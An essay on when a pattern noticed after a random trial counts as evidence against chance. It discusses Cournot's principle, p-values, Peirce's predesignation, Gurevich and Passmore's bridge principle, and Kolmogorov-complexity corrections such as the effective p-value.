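# Eliminating chance after the fact: when a pattern noticed in hindsight counts against randomness

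## Why a small probability alone does not rule out chance

People often infer from an improbable result that something other than chance produced it. Investigators do this when they suspect a rigged lottery or a loaded die, and medical researchers do it when more patients survive on a new drug than luck would explain. Statisticians have standard methods for such arguments when the investigator names the suspicious result before seeing the data. They agree far less when somebody notices the pattern only afterwards, because a person who already knows the result can fit the description to it. A small probability alone does not rule out chance, because every detailed outcome of a large lottery or a long run of coin tosses is extremely improbable, and one of them has to happen.

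Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, built a thought experiment on this fact, starting from a remark in Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026, first appeared in 1984). John is president of the state lottery of Georgia, which has about 10 million inhabitants. Anyone may buy as many tickets as they like, each ticket has a unique number, and a random draw of one number decides the winner. This year about 4 million people have bought a little over 10 million tickets. John bought none, but his wife Donna bought three, and she wins. The local media accuse John of corruption.

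John answers that the draw was fair and someone had to win. Every ticket holder had a small chance, except for a handful of people who bought many tickets. Nobody would have complained if a stranger with a few tickets had won, even though that stranger's chance would have been roughly the same as Donna's. John concludes that her win isn't strange and gives no reason to call the lottery rigged.

He is right about the arithmetic. Donna's chance was about 3 in 10,000,000, and since the average player held two and a half tickets, a typical player's chance was much the same. Most people would still want an inquiry. Shen (2020), in *Randomness Tests*, gives a similar real case, citing a BBC report from 2000 that President Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe had won the top prize in a lottery run by a partly state-owned bank.

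One reason to distrust John's defence is that it proves too much. Suppose Donna bought three tickets every year, in lotteries of the same size, and won ten years running. If the draws were fair, the probability of that history is about 6 × 10⁻⁶⁶. But any other list of ten winners who each held three tickets is just as improbable, and somebody had to win each year, so John could give the same defence again. His argument is missing something if it implies that no run of wins, however long, could count against the draw.

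### Equal probabilities

If a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times, with 0 written for tails and 1 for heads, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, each with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. A string of 1,000 zeros is therefore exactly as probable as any particular irregular string. Yet nearly everyone who saw the zeros would conclude that the coin was not fair, while nobody would conclude this from the irregular string. In *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, Shen (2009) asks how a hypothesis that gives every result the same probability can conflict with some results and not with others. He also imagines a factory that supplies a casino with ready-shuffled packs of cards and employs inspectors to hold back badly shuffled ones. A good shuffle makes all orderings of the pack equally probable, so it is unclear what an inspector could look for.

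In Vitányi's essay *Randomness*, an adversary invites bets on a coin that he says is fair, and it comes up heads a hundred times in a row. Accused of cheating, he answers, as John does, that every sequence of a hundred tosses has the same probability and that one of them had to come up. Vitányi concedes that classical probability theory offers no basis for challenging an outcome after it has happened. The reply is an old one, and he quotes a passage from Boswell's *Life of Johnson* in which a Dr Beattie thinks it remarkable that he chanced to see both hackney coaches No. 1 and No. 1000, the first and the last. Samuel Johnson tells him that he had an equal chance of seeing any other two numbers.

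About individual outcomes, Johnson and John are both right. Whatever makes the thousand zeros suspicious, then, it cannot be their probability alone.

### The terms of a test

The following terms, most of them from Gurevich and Passmore, help explain what else is involved. A *trial* is a single run of a process with a defined set of possible *outcomes*. In the lottery, each outcome is that a particular ticket holder wins. The outcome could instead be the winning ticket number, as long as the choice is explicit. An *event* is a set of outcomes, and it happens if the actual outcome is in the set. The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the trial follows a stated probability distribution, or one of a stated family of distributions. This is the "chance" that an accuser wants to eliminate. For the lottery, it is the claim that each person's probability of winning is proportional to the number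 of tickets they hold.

One outcome belongs to many events. When Donna wins, the event "some ticket holder wins" also happens, and its probability was 1. So does the event "the winner holds exactly three tickets", which had a probability of 15 per cent if 500,000 people held three each. The event "Donna wins" had a probability of 0.0000003. So we can't say how improbable "what happened" was until somebody chooses an event. The *focal event* is the one somebody singles out as counting against the null hypothesis if it occurs.

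An event is *negligible* if its probability under the null hypothesis is below the threshold agreed for that kind of case. If the null hypothesis is a family of distributions, the probability must be below the threshold under every one of them. Suppose the null hypothesis for a coin is only that its chance of heads is between 0.49 and 0.51. A run of 1,000 heads is still negligible, because even if the chance of heads is 0.51, the run has a probability below 10⁻²⁹².

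### Cournot's principle

The axioms of probability determine how probabilities combine, but not what a ticket holder should expect or what a court should conclude. The rule traditionally used to connect the mathematics with actual events is now called Cournot's principle. Its shortest form is that an event with very small probability will not happen.

Jacob Bernoulli gave the first version within mathematical probability in *The Art of Conjecturing*, published posthumously in 1713. He called a thing morally certain if its probability falls imperceptibly short of certainty, and morally impossible if its probability is no greater than that shortfall. He argued that people have to treat moral certainty as certainty because full certainty is rarely attainable, and he wanted magistrates to fix the level. Bernoulli had proved that in a long enough series of independent trials, the frequency of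 an event will very probably lie close to its probability. As Shafer and Vovk (2006) explain in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, he had to treat "very probably" as "certainly" to use an observed frequency as an estimate of the probability.

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot went further in 1843. He observed that a heavy cone balancing on its tip is mathematically possible but physically impossible, because the probability is vanishingly small. He then claimed that probability theory gains empirical meaning only by ruling out such events. Paul Lévy gave the clearest statement of this view in the 1920s. He held that equally likely cases were enough to build the mathematics on, but that the resulting probabilities remained subjective until one added the notion of a very unlikely event. In the 1940s Émile Borel began calling the principle "the single law of chance".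 Maurice Fréchet coined the name "Cournot's principle" in 1949, according to *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006).

When Andrei Kolmogorov published the modern axioms of probability in 1933, he devoted about two pages to how they relate to experience and stated two principles. By Principle A, one can be practically certain that over many repetitions the frequency of an event will differ only slightly from its probability. By Principle B, which is Cournot's principle, one can be practically certain that an event with a very small probability will not occur in a single trial. Cournot's principle is still in use. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) describes it as the central principle in applications of probability, and *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) lists recent work on its role in statistical and quantum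 mechanics.

Principle A alone gives a circular account of probability as long-run frequency. We observe only finite runs, and for these the theory shows only that a large gap between frequency and probability is highly improbable, which explains probability by probability. Shen argues that escaping this circle requires some version of Cournot's principle. In a million tosses of a fair coin, for example, the number of tails has only a minute probability of differing from 500,000 by more than 100,000. If we assume that this event will not happen, we can expect a frequency near one half. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) accordingly mentions the argument that Principle B makes Principle A redundant. Shafer and Vovk are more cautious, because the derivation requires Principle B to hold for long series of repetitions, where the model may be less accurate than it is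 for one trial.

Fréchet distinguished a strong and a weak form of the principle. Under the strong form, an event of small probability that was singled out in advance will not happen on the trial in question. Under the weak form, such events happen very rarely in repeated trials. Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov held the strong form. John's accusers need it too, because their case concerns a single lottery draw. John can accept that organisers' wives rarely win and still attribute this win to chance.

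### What the slogan leaves out

The short form of Cournot's principle is false if taken literally. In a 2026 article for *ERCIM News*, Shafer gives the counterexample of a lottery, in which one ticket will win even though each was unlikely to. Shafer (2024) reports in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* that many mathematicians and philosophers now consider this "lottery paradox" a decisive objection, and quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms calling the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". In nineteenth-century Britain, John Venn was already complaining of people who assume that a very unlikely thing will not happen at all. In Germany, Johannes von Kries objected that Bernoulli's theorem shows only that a large deviation is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes, and not whether it will occur. Shafer and Vovk think the dispute between Cournot and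 von Kries can be seen as a quibble about words, since both men would act as if the deviation were not going to happen. The lottery paradox is a more serious objection because a ticket that was unlikely to win always does.

Gurevich and Passmore, who rely on the principle, agree that in its usual wording it "does not hold water". They repair it by stating conditions that its users had mostly left unspoken. If someone specifies one event of negligible probability before a trial, and the trial runs only once, it is practically certain that the event will not happen.

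We can be practically certain that a given event of negligible probability won't happen, but this certainty doesn't extend to a large set of such events. Before the draw in Georgia, each of the 4,000,000 players had some probability of winning. Practically all of these probabilities were negligible, yet exactly one player would win. In general, if N events each have probability at most ε, the probability that at least one of them happens can be as high as Nε, which is not small once N is large. Kolmogorov similarly remarked that even if each of a very large number of assertions is practically certain, nothing follows about whether they are all true together.

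This condition can be hard to apply. Suppose many people watch the same trial, each having named in advance an event of probability ε, and one of the events happens. It seems natural to multiply ε by the number of observers, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. But the observer whose event happened can object that she knew nothing of the others, and that strangers' guesses cannot weaken her finding. Shen knows of no really convincing answer to this objection. The question matters in practice. If a thousand researchers in one laboratory each test a true null hypothesis with a threshold of 0.05, about fifty of them will get a significant result by chance.

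Repetition can also make an improbable event likely. The probability of tossing twenty heads in a row is about one in a million. If a million people each toss a coin twenty times, the probability that at least one of them gets twenty heads is about 61 per cent. Kolmogorov noted that even an event of probability zero may occur in a sufficiently long series of experiments, and that Principle B excludes it only on a particular, unrepeated trial.

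The condition most relevant to the lottery is that the event must be specified before the outcome. Shen illustrates this with Rosencrantz and Guildenstern, who see a coin come up heads 85 times in a row in Tom Stoppard's play. Suppose Rosencrantz instead tosses a coin 85 times, writes down the sequence he gets, and then announces a focal event containing only that sequence. The event has probability 2⁻⁸⁵, about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁶, and it has happened. But he would have announced a "negligible" event whatever the coin did. His procedure rejects a fair coin with probability 1, so 2⁻⁸⁵ does not measure his risk of error. If he had shown Guildenstern the sequence first and the tosses had then reproduced it, the evidence against a fair coin would be overwhelming.

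The government behind an old French lottery relied on the same distinction. The lottery drew five numbers out of ninety, which gives 43,949,268 possible results if order does not count, so every draw produced a result with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Yet Shafer recounts that the government ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five numbers in advance. In his *ERCIM News* article, Shafer requires advance specification by treating a test as an imaginary bet. Someone who doubts a set of probabilities bets against them, and discredits them by multiplying the stake many times over. A dollar bet on Donna at fair odds would return more than three million dollars, but only if it was placed before the draw.

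### From the principle to significance tests

When its conditions are met, the principle can be used as a test. The tester names a focal event of negligible probability, runs the trial, and rejects the null hypothesis if the event happens. The reasoning resembles a proof by contradiction, except that it relies on practical certainty instead of certainty. If the tester rejects the hypothesis, either it is false or a rare accident has occurred. The threshold for a negligible probability limits how often such accidents occur, because the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is no greater than the probability of the focal event.

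Gurevich and Passmore take this to be the basic idea of Ronald Fisher's significance tests. They also count Fisher among the supporters of Cournot's principle, but Shafer's account gives reason to doubt this. According to Shafer, British statisticians, including Fisher, didn't need the principle and came to treat significance testing as separate from the meaning of probability. He says that continental statisticians who accepted the principle needed no further justification for testing. Fisher's tests depend on the same conditions whether or not he accepted the principle.

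In Fisher's approach, the focal event comes from a *p-value*. The investigator chooses a statistic, a number calculated from the outcome, and the p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. For 1,000 coin tosses, the statistic might be the distance between the number of heads and 500. If 560 heads come up, the p-value is the probability of a distance of 60 or more, which is about 1 in 6,000. Every exact sequence still has the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but statisticians avoid the equal-probability puzzle by using a statistic instead of the sequence, because the statistic's possible values are far from equally probable.

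We can calculate a p-value for the lottery in the same way if we rank the ticket holders by how close they are to John. Donna comes first, so the p-value of her win is her own chance of winning, 3 in 10,000,000. If a cousin had won, and the cousin and everyone closer to John held 20 tickets in total, the p-value would be 20 in 10,000,000. Both figures depend on the ranking, so they have their usual meaning only if someone chose it before the draw.

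*On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (Shafer, 2026) shows that people were testing in this way long before Fisher. In 1826 Joseph Fourier published a table of the deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probabilities of 1/2, 1/20, 1/200, 1/2,000 and 1/20,000. In 1830 Siméon-Denis Poisson used the theory behind the table to ask whether variations in the ratio of boys to girls among French births could be due to chance. "Significant" as a technical term goes back to Francis Edgeworth in 1885, and "p-value" entered statistics in the 1920s. Nineteenth-century investigators were already searching their data for significant results, a practice now known as p-hacking. Investigators who do this drop the condition of advance specification without telling the reader.

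### How small is small enough

No theorem fixes the threshold, and the proposals differ by many orders of magnitude.

| Proposal | Probability small enough to neglect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, 1713 | 1/100 or 1/1,000, for magistrates to decide | Gurevich and Passmore |
| Buffon, 1777 | 1/10,000 | Shafer and Vovk |
| Fourier, 1820s | about 1/45,000 (a deviation of 4.2 standard deviations) | Shafer |
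| Borel, 1939 | 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial, 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic | Shafer and Vovk |
| Recent scientific practice | 0.05, with a proposal of 0.005 for new discoveries | Shen |

Borel, whom Shen quotes, argued that for practical purposes one may ignore a risk of one in a million. Fewer than a million people lived in Paris, he wrote, and the newspapers reported strange accidents to some of them every day. Life would be impossible for anyone who feared all of these accidents.

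Donna's win, at 3 × 10⁻⁷, falls below Borel's human limit and far above his terrestrial one. Which limit applies depends on the consequences of a mistake, and Shen holds that graver consequences call for a smaller threshold. He notes that 72 authors signed the proposal to lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, while other researchers regard any fixed threshold as bad practice. Gurevich and Passmore point out that a court using such limits would need one for "preponderance of evidence" and another for "beyond a reasonable doubt", and would have to revise them with experience, for instance after DNA evidence had overturned convictions. They then assume that each field has an agreed, current threshold. The problem of hindsight can still be studied under that assumption, because no threshold removes it. The thousand zeros and every jumbled sequence of the same length each have probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰,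 far below even Borel's cosmic limit.

### Patterns noticed afterwards

Nobody in Georgia singled out Donna or the organiser's family before the draw, so Cournot's principle does not apply. It neither justifies John's accusers in rejecting the null hypothesis nor supports John's claim that nothing strange has happened.

Many other suspicions arise in the same way. Shen imagines buying *A Million Random Digits*, a real book, and finding it full of zeros. A buyer who had said beforehand that this might happen would plainly have grounds for complaint, but one who had said nothing would surely complain too. The case is less clear if the digits turn out to be the decimal expansion of 8.5π, which hardly anyone would think of before studying the book closely. Sometimes the data exist before anyone asks the question, as when Kepler analysed observations of the planets. If we always required advance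 specification, we would have to disregard all such discoveries, but if we dropped the requirement, Rosencrantz could reject every coin he tosses. Gurevich and Passmore look for a middle way with what they call the bridge principle, which requires only that the specification be independent of the trial, even if someone writes it down after the result is known.

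## What it means for a later specification to be independent

Someone who writes a specification after a trial may have fitted it to the outcome, and the bridge principle is useful only if we can tell when she did not. On the strictest view we never can, so only patterns specified before the trial, which cannot have been fitted to the outcome, count against chance. The *narrow bridge principle*, which Gurevich and Passmore state but set aside as too restrictive, admits a later specification if its author had no information about the outcome. Their full bridge principle also admits specifications so succinct that somebody could naturally have written them beforehand, even if the person who wrote them knew the result.

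### Only patterns named in advance

Peirce (1883), in *A Theory of Probable Inference*, argued that an investigator who wants to generalise from a sample must decide which characteristic she is looking for before she examines it. He called this strict requirement "predesignation". If she looks first, she can always find some obscure characteristic that the sampled objects share, even if nothing else in their class has it. As an example, he took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who had died aged 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three, and so does the first digit raised to the power of the second. The prime factors of each age, counting one as a factor, add up to a multiple of three. Nobody would expect the next poet's age at death to have these properties.

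Peirce thought scientists often made this mistake. The chemist Lyon Playfair had noticed that the specific gravities of diamond, graphite and charcoal are close to the square, cube and fourth roots of 12, the atomic weight of carbon, and he proposed that other elements followed the same rule. One form of silicon fitted only after he halved the atomic weight, and boron needed another adjustment. Peirce set aside every value that had helped shape the formula. Four of the remaining eight agreed with it. He then paired specific gravities with the atomic weights of the wrong elements, and concluded that Playfair's agreements were no more frequent than chance would produce.

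Bailey (2024), in *Extraterrestrial aliens made this rock*, takes a harder line. He lists twenty four-digit measurements of an ordinary rock, calculates that a rock with exactly these measurements has a probability of one in 10⁸⁰, and draws the mock conclusion that aliens made it. One mistake is treating the measurements as unrelated, when a rock's thickness at one point limits its thickness nearby. But his main objection is that someone chose the event after measuring. He holds that in most cases this "completely nullifies" the argument, because we should ask how probable the result is given that we have observed it, and that probability is one.

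That last step would also dismiss good evidence against chance. Any event has probability one given that it has happened, even if somebody named it in advance. By this reasoning, Rosencrantz would have no evidence against a coin that reproduced a sequence he had already shown Guildenstern. A test uses the probability of the event under the null hypothesis. A better reason to dismiss the argument about the rock is that the same calculation would have given one in 10⁸⁰ whatever the measurements had been.

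Bailey's examples from finance show why the strict position appeals to people who work with large data sets. An analyst with five years of daily prices who tries more than 45 versions of a trading strategy is likely to find one with a Sharpe ratio (a standard measure of financial return) of 1 or more, even if none of them has any merit. Mayo (2018), in *Tour III Auditing*, quotes a 1936 warning from Egon Pearson and Chandra Sekar that anyone who studies a sample closely is almost certain to find some feature that would be exceptional under the null hypothesis. Recent statements of Cournot's principle also require the event to be specified in advance. The version in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* covers only a "pre-specified event of small probability".

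Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, shares the worry but thinks the problem is how easily the procedure would have produced such a finding if the finding were false, rather than lateness itself. Suppose the police compare a DNA profile from a crime scene with a large database and find one match. They identify their suspect only by searching the data, passing over thousands of non-matches. If false matches are rare enough, the search doesn't weaken the case, and each non-match strengthens it by practically excluding another person. Specifying a pattern before the outcome is good evidence that nobody fitted it to the outcome, but on this view other evidence could serve as well.

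### A specifier who knows nothing

Gurevich and Passmore present much of their paper as a conversation with a character called Quisani, who at first sees no sense in predictions made after the event. If Grant draws the king of spades from a pack, that is not surprising. If he announces the king of spades and then draws it, he is probably a magician. But suppose Grant draws the king of spades without announcing anything, and Yuri then names the card, apparently without having communicated with him. Quisani admits that this is surprising too, and decides that the specifier must not have even partial knowledge of the outcome.

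The narrow principle is as well founded as Cournot's. Suppose that every event Yuri might name has a probability of at most ε, and that the outcome has no influence on which one he picks. The probability that the outcome falls within the event he picks is then an average of numbers no larger than ε, so it is also at most ε. This holds whether he picks before or after the outcome occurs. For a single card ε is 1/52, which is not negligible, but if Grant and Yuri reshuffled the pack each time, the probability of four successes in a row would be about one in 7.3 million. The calculation no longer holds if Yuri has partial knowledge of the outcome. If he has glimpsed that the card is a spade, his chance of naming it correctly rises to one in 13.

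A late specification leaves open the additional possibility that the specifier learned the outcome. We suspect the draw when Grant names a card and then draws it, but when Yuri names the card afterwards, the draw may have been fair and Yuri may have received a signal, as Quisani suspects. So the narrow principle supports rejecting the null hypothesis only as far as we trust that the specifier didn't know the outcome.

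Such ignorance is also rare. Shen points out that people usually look at their data before discussing them, and that whether someone chose a test without knowing the data is more subjective than whether she chose it before the experiment. Gurevich and Passmore would ideally have the suspicion come from someone who has heard nothing of the result. When everyone knows the result, they advise us to imagine being such a person. But someone who imagines not knowing who won the lottery still knows, so the narrow principle can't justify the specification she produces.

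### Specifications that need no ignorance

Gurevich and Passmore go beyond the narrow principle because of cases like a coin tossed 41 times. Quisani would think nothing of an irregular outcome, but would suspect cheating if every toss except the last came up heads. Each of these outcomes has probability 2⁻⁴¹, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³, and nobody predicted either. Quisani suggests that the second is special because its specification is particularly simple. Gurevich and Passmore agree, and add that this simplicity makes the outcome independent of the trial. Gurevich (2014), in *Impugning Alleged Randomness*, goes further and says that a description is "more independent of anything" when the shortest program that produces it is shorter. A few slides later he claims only that a succinct specification "may be viewed" as independent. The intelligent design theorist William Dembski also uses low complexity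 to argue that an event was implicitly specified.

Succinctness is harder to measure than this example suggests. Quisani notes that the phrase "all tosses but the last one came up heads" has 41 characters, spaces included, as many as the string of heads and tails. The string is arguably the simpler specification, since it uses only two letters and the Latin alphabet has far more. The phrase has a clear advantage only in longer trials. With 1,000 tosses, it would still have 41 characters, but the string would have 1,000.

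According to *Coincidences and the encounter problem* (2011), people find an event unexpected when it is simpler than the null hypothesis would lead them to expect. The size of the surprise is the complexity of producing the event in the world, as the observer understands it, minus the complexity of the observer's description. Producing 41 tosses of a fair coin takes 41 binary choices, while the observer needs only a short phrase to describe the result. This explains Quisani's reaction, but it doesn't show that Quisani is entitled to reject the null hypothesis.

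The table shows how the three positions treat several cases. "Yes" means the specification is admissible. Unless otherwise noted, the person who notices the pattern already knows the outcome.

| Case | Advance naming only | Narrow bridge | Full bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has not seen a card names it afterwards | No | Yes | Yes |
| 41 tosses are all heads but the last | No | No | Yes |
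| A book of random digits contains only zeros | No | No | Yes |
| The book contains the digits of 8.5π | No | No | Depends on what "succinct" means |
| Every third bit of a sequence alternates | No | No | Yes |
| An irregular sequence repeats an earlier one | No | No | Yes, if the earlier sequence counts as background |
| One of many observers names the right event in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

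The book of zeros is the hardest case for the strict position, which would have to reject the buyer's complaint. According to Shen, the complaint is valid because the test is so simple that the buyer could have formulated it before opening the book.

This explanation works less well for 8.5π, because hardly anyone would think of that number before studying the digits. The specification is still very succinct, since a short program can print the digits. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible books of a million digits. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them were as easy to describe as 8.5π, the probability that random digits would match any of these would be only 10⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰. The match is convincing because so few descriptions are that short, whether or not anyone would have thought of this one.

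In a case from Shen's 2009 paper, somebody produces 1,000 bits that look random until another person points out that every third bit alternates between 0 and 1. Shen thinks we would probably stop believing that the bits came from a fair coin. The whole sequence may have no short description, because the other 667 bits can be completely irregular, but the event that every third bit alternates does have one. That event has a probability of 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. So the complexity of the focal event is what matters here, and the event may be far simpler than the outcome.

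Suppose that a coin produces 1,000 irregular bits that match, bit for bit, a sequence somebody recorded last year. Neither sequence has a short description, yet Shen expects that we wouldn't believe the new one came from coin tossing. One of Shen's suggestions is to treat the two sequences as a single long observation, which is fairly simple because its second half repeats its first. However, the null hypothesis may not cover the earlier sequence, which could have come from anywhere. Shen's other suggestion is to measure complexity relative to all the information available before the experiment. Given last year's record, "the same again" is a very short description. The description must also identify the record, and the observer may have searched many. But even if she had compared the new sequence with 10¹⁸ old ones, the probability of a match by chance would be at most about 10⁻²⁸³.

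### When many people name events in advance

The case of the many observers is awkward for all three positions, because the specification counts as independent under each of them. Suppose that 1,048,576 people, with no information about how a coin will land, each write down a different sequence of 20 tosses, so that together they cover every possibility. One of them must be right, although the sequence she named had a probability below one in a million. If a newspaper reports only her success, its readers learn nothing about the coin, because the newspaper used the outcome to choose which observer to report, even though she chose her sequence independently of it.

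Peirce recognized the problem when he wrote that naming n characters in advance is equivalent to making n different inductions from the same instances. Mayo describes a study from the late 1940s in which William Sewell handled this well. Sewell tested whether breast feeding, gradual weaning and other practices that Freudian psychologists recommended led to better-adjusted children. Of his 460 significance tests, 18 were significant at the 0.05 level, 11 of them in the direction the psychologists expected. One would expect 23 significant results by chance alone. Sewell counted the failures as well as the successes and concluded that he could not reject the null hypothesis.

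### The argument from succinctness

Gurevich and Passmore don't set out their case for succinctness premise by premise, but it seems to run as follows.

1. If someone specifies a negligible event before a trial, it is practically certain that the event will not happen.
2. The date of the specification matters only because it guarantees that the outcome did not influence the choice of event.
3. If a specification is succinct enough, somebody who knew the set-up but not the outcome could naturally have written it.
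4. A specification that such a person could naturally have written is independent of the outcome, whoever actually wrote it.
5. So it is practically certain that a negligible event with such a specification will not happen, and if it does happen we may reject the null hypothesis.

Premise 1 is Cournot's principle, and the calculation for Yuri's card supports premise 2. Premise 3 is plausible for the book of zeros but doubtful for 8.5π. I expect most critics to attack premise 4.

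"Could have written" is a weaker condition than "wrote", because people could have written a great many things beforehand, including every irregular string of 41 letters. The word "naturally" is meant to exclude these, but what comes naturally varies from person to person, and someone who already knows the outcome is badly placed to judge it. Premise 1 also concerns a single event. An investigator who could naturally have named any of a thousand patterns is in much the same position as a thousand observers who named one each.

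An investigator may also pick a simple pattern because the outcome displays it. Each property of the poets' ages fits into a short sentence, and Peirce found all three by looking at the ages. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin six times and compares the last three tosses with the first three. The last three may repeat the first three in the same order or in reverse, either as they are or with heads and tails exchanged. Each of these four patterns has a probability of 1/8 and is easy to describe briefly. But 24 of the 64 possible outcomes fit at least one of them, so an investigator who looks for such patterns afterwards will find one 37.5 per cent of the time.

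### Borel's stars and Shen's reply

Borel discussed the same difficulty in a passage that Shen quotes from a 1920 book. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had wondered whether an equilateral triangle of stars needs a special explanation. Borel observed that nobody finds it strange if the angle between two stars is exactly 13°42′51.7″, because nobody would have asked about that value before measuring it. He then asked whether we should have the same reservations about a remarkable value, such as the 60-degree angles of an equilateral triangle. He answered that we should be very wary of finding a circumstance remarkable if we did not specify it beforehand, because so many circumstances can look remarkable from some point of view. A right angle or three stars in a straight line would also have attracted attention, and 5,000 stars form nearly 21 billion triangles.

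Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who appear in an imaginary staging in Mayo's (2017) *Jerzy Neyman and “Les Miserables Citations”*, were inclined to think that Bertrand and Borel were considering slightly different problems. In any case, Borel's remark is a warning, not a prohibition. He urges caution because there are many remarkable circumstances, and how much caution is needed depends on how many there are.

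Shen turns this into a procedure. If N events, each with a probability of at most ε, are at least as remarkable as the one that happened, the investigator should test their union, which has a probability of at most Nε, instead of the single event she noticed. In his 2009 paper, Shen adds that this union can be regarded as specified before the experiment, and he mentions his own paper as a place where it has been. If the limit on complexity is low compared with the number of tosses, there are few enough simple events that the union of all the improbable ones is still improbable. Cournot's principle then applies directly, because the union is a single event.

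With this reply, the argument no longer needs premises 3 and 4. The investigator may have studied the outcome at length and picked the pattern because it was there. If the simple and improbable event she announces has happened, the outcome must lie in the union, and a fair coin rarely produces such an outcome. In the example with six tosses, the union has a probability of 3/8, so finding a pattern means nothing. If someone tosses the coin 60 times and compares the last 30 tosses with the first 30, each of the four events has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, and their union has a probability below four in a billion. The descriptions are just as short in both cases, but only in the longer trial would a match be good evidence against a fair coin.

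Peirce had a similar idea in 1883, so he held the strict position only in part. He calculated that an investigator who names 1,000 characters in advance needs only about 25 times as many instances to be as secure as one who names a single character. With 100 times as many instances, she could name ten billion. Nobody can think of that many, so for very large samples the limits of our imagination and experience already act as a predesignation. Peirce thought there were seldom as many as 1,000 striking characters. He took this to be the real meaning of the rule that a hypothesis should be simple, where "simple" means "familiar". He still advised investigators to pass over most suggestions of this kind until something made them more plausible, because people naturally attach too much importance to them.

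Shen's reply also narrows the gap between the strict position and the full bridge principle. A published list of simple events is a commitment made in advance, so someone who insists on predesignation could accept a test based on it. But the list has to be definite. If an investigator can choose her language after seeing the outcome, she can give any sequence a one-word name, and then every outcome belongs to some "simple" event. Shen concedes that his scheme is not very precise, but he thinks the only alternative to requiring that an event be simple is requiring that someone specify it before the observation, which is problematic too.

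### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A specification can be independent without being succinct. If Yuri, knowing nothing of the tosses, named an irregular string of 41 heads and tails and the tosses matched it, the length of his specification would not weaken the evidence. Last year's record is just as irregular, and a match with it is just as suspicious. If we counted these specifications as short relative to what Yuri said or to the record, "succinct" would cover anything we can point to in a source the outcome did not influence, and the claim that independence requires succinctness would be almost empty.

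Succinctness is not sufficient either, as the six tosses show. A succinct specification chosen in hindsight can count against the null hypothesis if two further conditions hold. The event's probability must remain negligible after we allow for every other event at least as easy to describe, and nobody can have adapted the language of description to the outcome.

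## How description length corrects for hindsight

Shen's reply to Borel treats hindsight as a counting problem. Suppose k patterns, each with probability p, would have impressed the investigator as much as the one she noticed. She should then apply the Bonferroni correction to patterns instead of observers, and compare kp rather than p with her threshold.

Finding k is the hard part, because nobody keeps a list of the patterns they would have found remarkable, and Borel said only that there were very many. But an investigator who has described her pattern briefly can set an upper bound on k without such a list, because there are only so many short descriptions.

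### Counting descriptions

In 1965 Kolmogorov defined the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) explains this in terms of decompression. If U is an algorithm that turns binary strings into binary strings, then y is a description of x when U outputs x on input y. The complexity of x relative to U is the number of bits in its shortest description, regardless of how long U takes to run. We can write any event with finitely many outcomes as a string that lists them, so these events have complexities too, and a short program may produce a very long list.

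Different algorithms give different complexities, but Kolmogorov noticed that some give descriptions nearly as short as those of any other algorithm. One such algorithm, U, reads a program at the start of its input and runs it on the rest. Shen compares this to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own decompression program. If another algorithm V has a 50-bit description of x, and a program for V takes v bits, then U has a description of x with 50 + v bits. The extra v bits are the same for every x. An algorithm is *optimal* if any other algorithm's descriptions are shorter by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. *Kolmogorov complexity*, written C(x), is complexity relative to a fixed optimal algorithm, so its value is definite only up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

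The counting theorem holds in every language. There is one binary string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on up to 2ᵏ of length k, which makes 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 strings in total. Each describes at most one object, so fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ objects have descriptions of at most k bits. Similarly, there are too few short files to represent all the long ones, so nobody should believe a company that advertises a program able to shrink every long file by a tenth, an example Shen leaves to the reader.

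It also follows that most strings are about as complex as they can be. Fewer than one in 128 strings of length n have a complexity below n − 7, and no string has a complexity much above n, because a program can contain the whole string and print it.

### The effective p-value

Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, put the counting theorem and the Bonferroni correction together. An event A with complexity C(A) belongs to a family of about 2^C(A) events that are at least as easy to describe. If we correct for the size of that family, we get what they call the *effective p-value*:

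2^C(A) × Pr[A]

Here Pr[A] is the probability of the event under the null hypothesis. Each additional bit of description doubles the penalty, so it is worth including only if it at least halves the probability.

They use the formula to compare two arguments against a null hypothesis. The first rests on an event with complexity 100 and probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the second on an event with complexity 1,000 and probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The effective p-values are 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the second argument is stronger even though its event takes ten times as long to describe. An argument's strength depends on how far the event's improbability, in bits, exceeds its description length. Rosencrantz's irregular sequence of 85 tosses had a probability of 2⁻⁸⁵, but it probably takes about 85 bits to describe, so its effective p-value is about 1.

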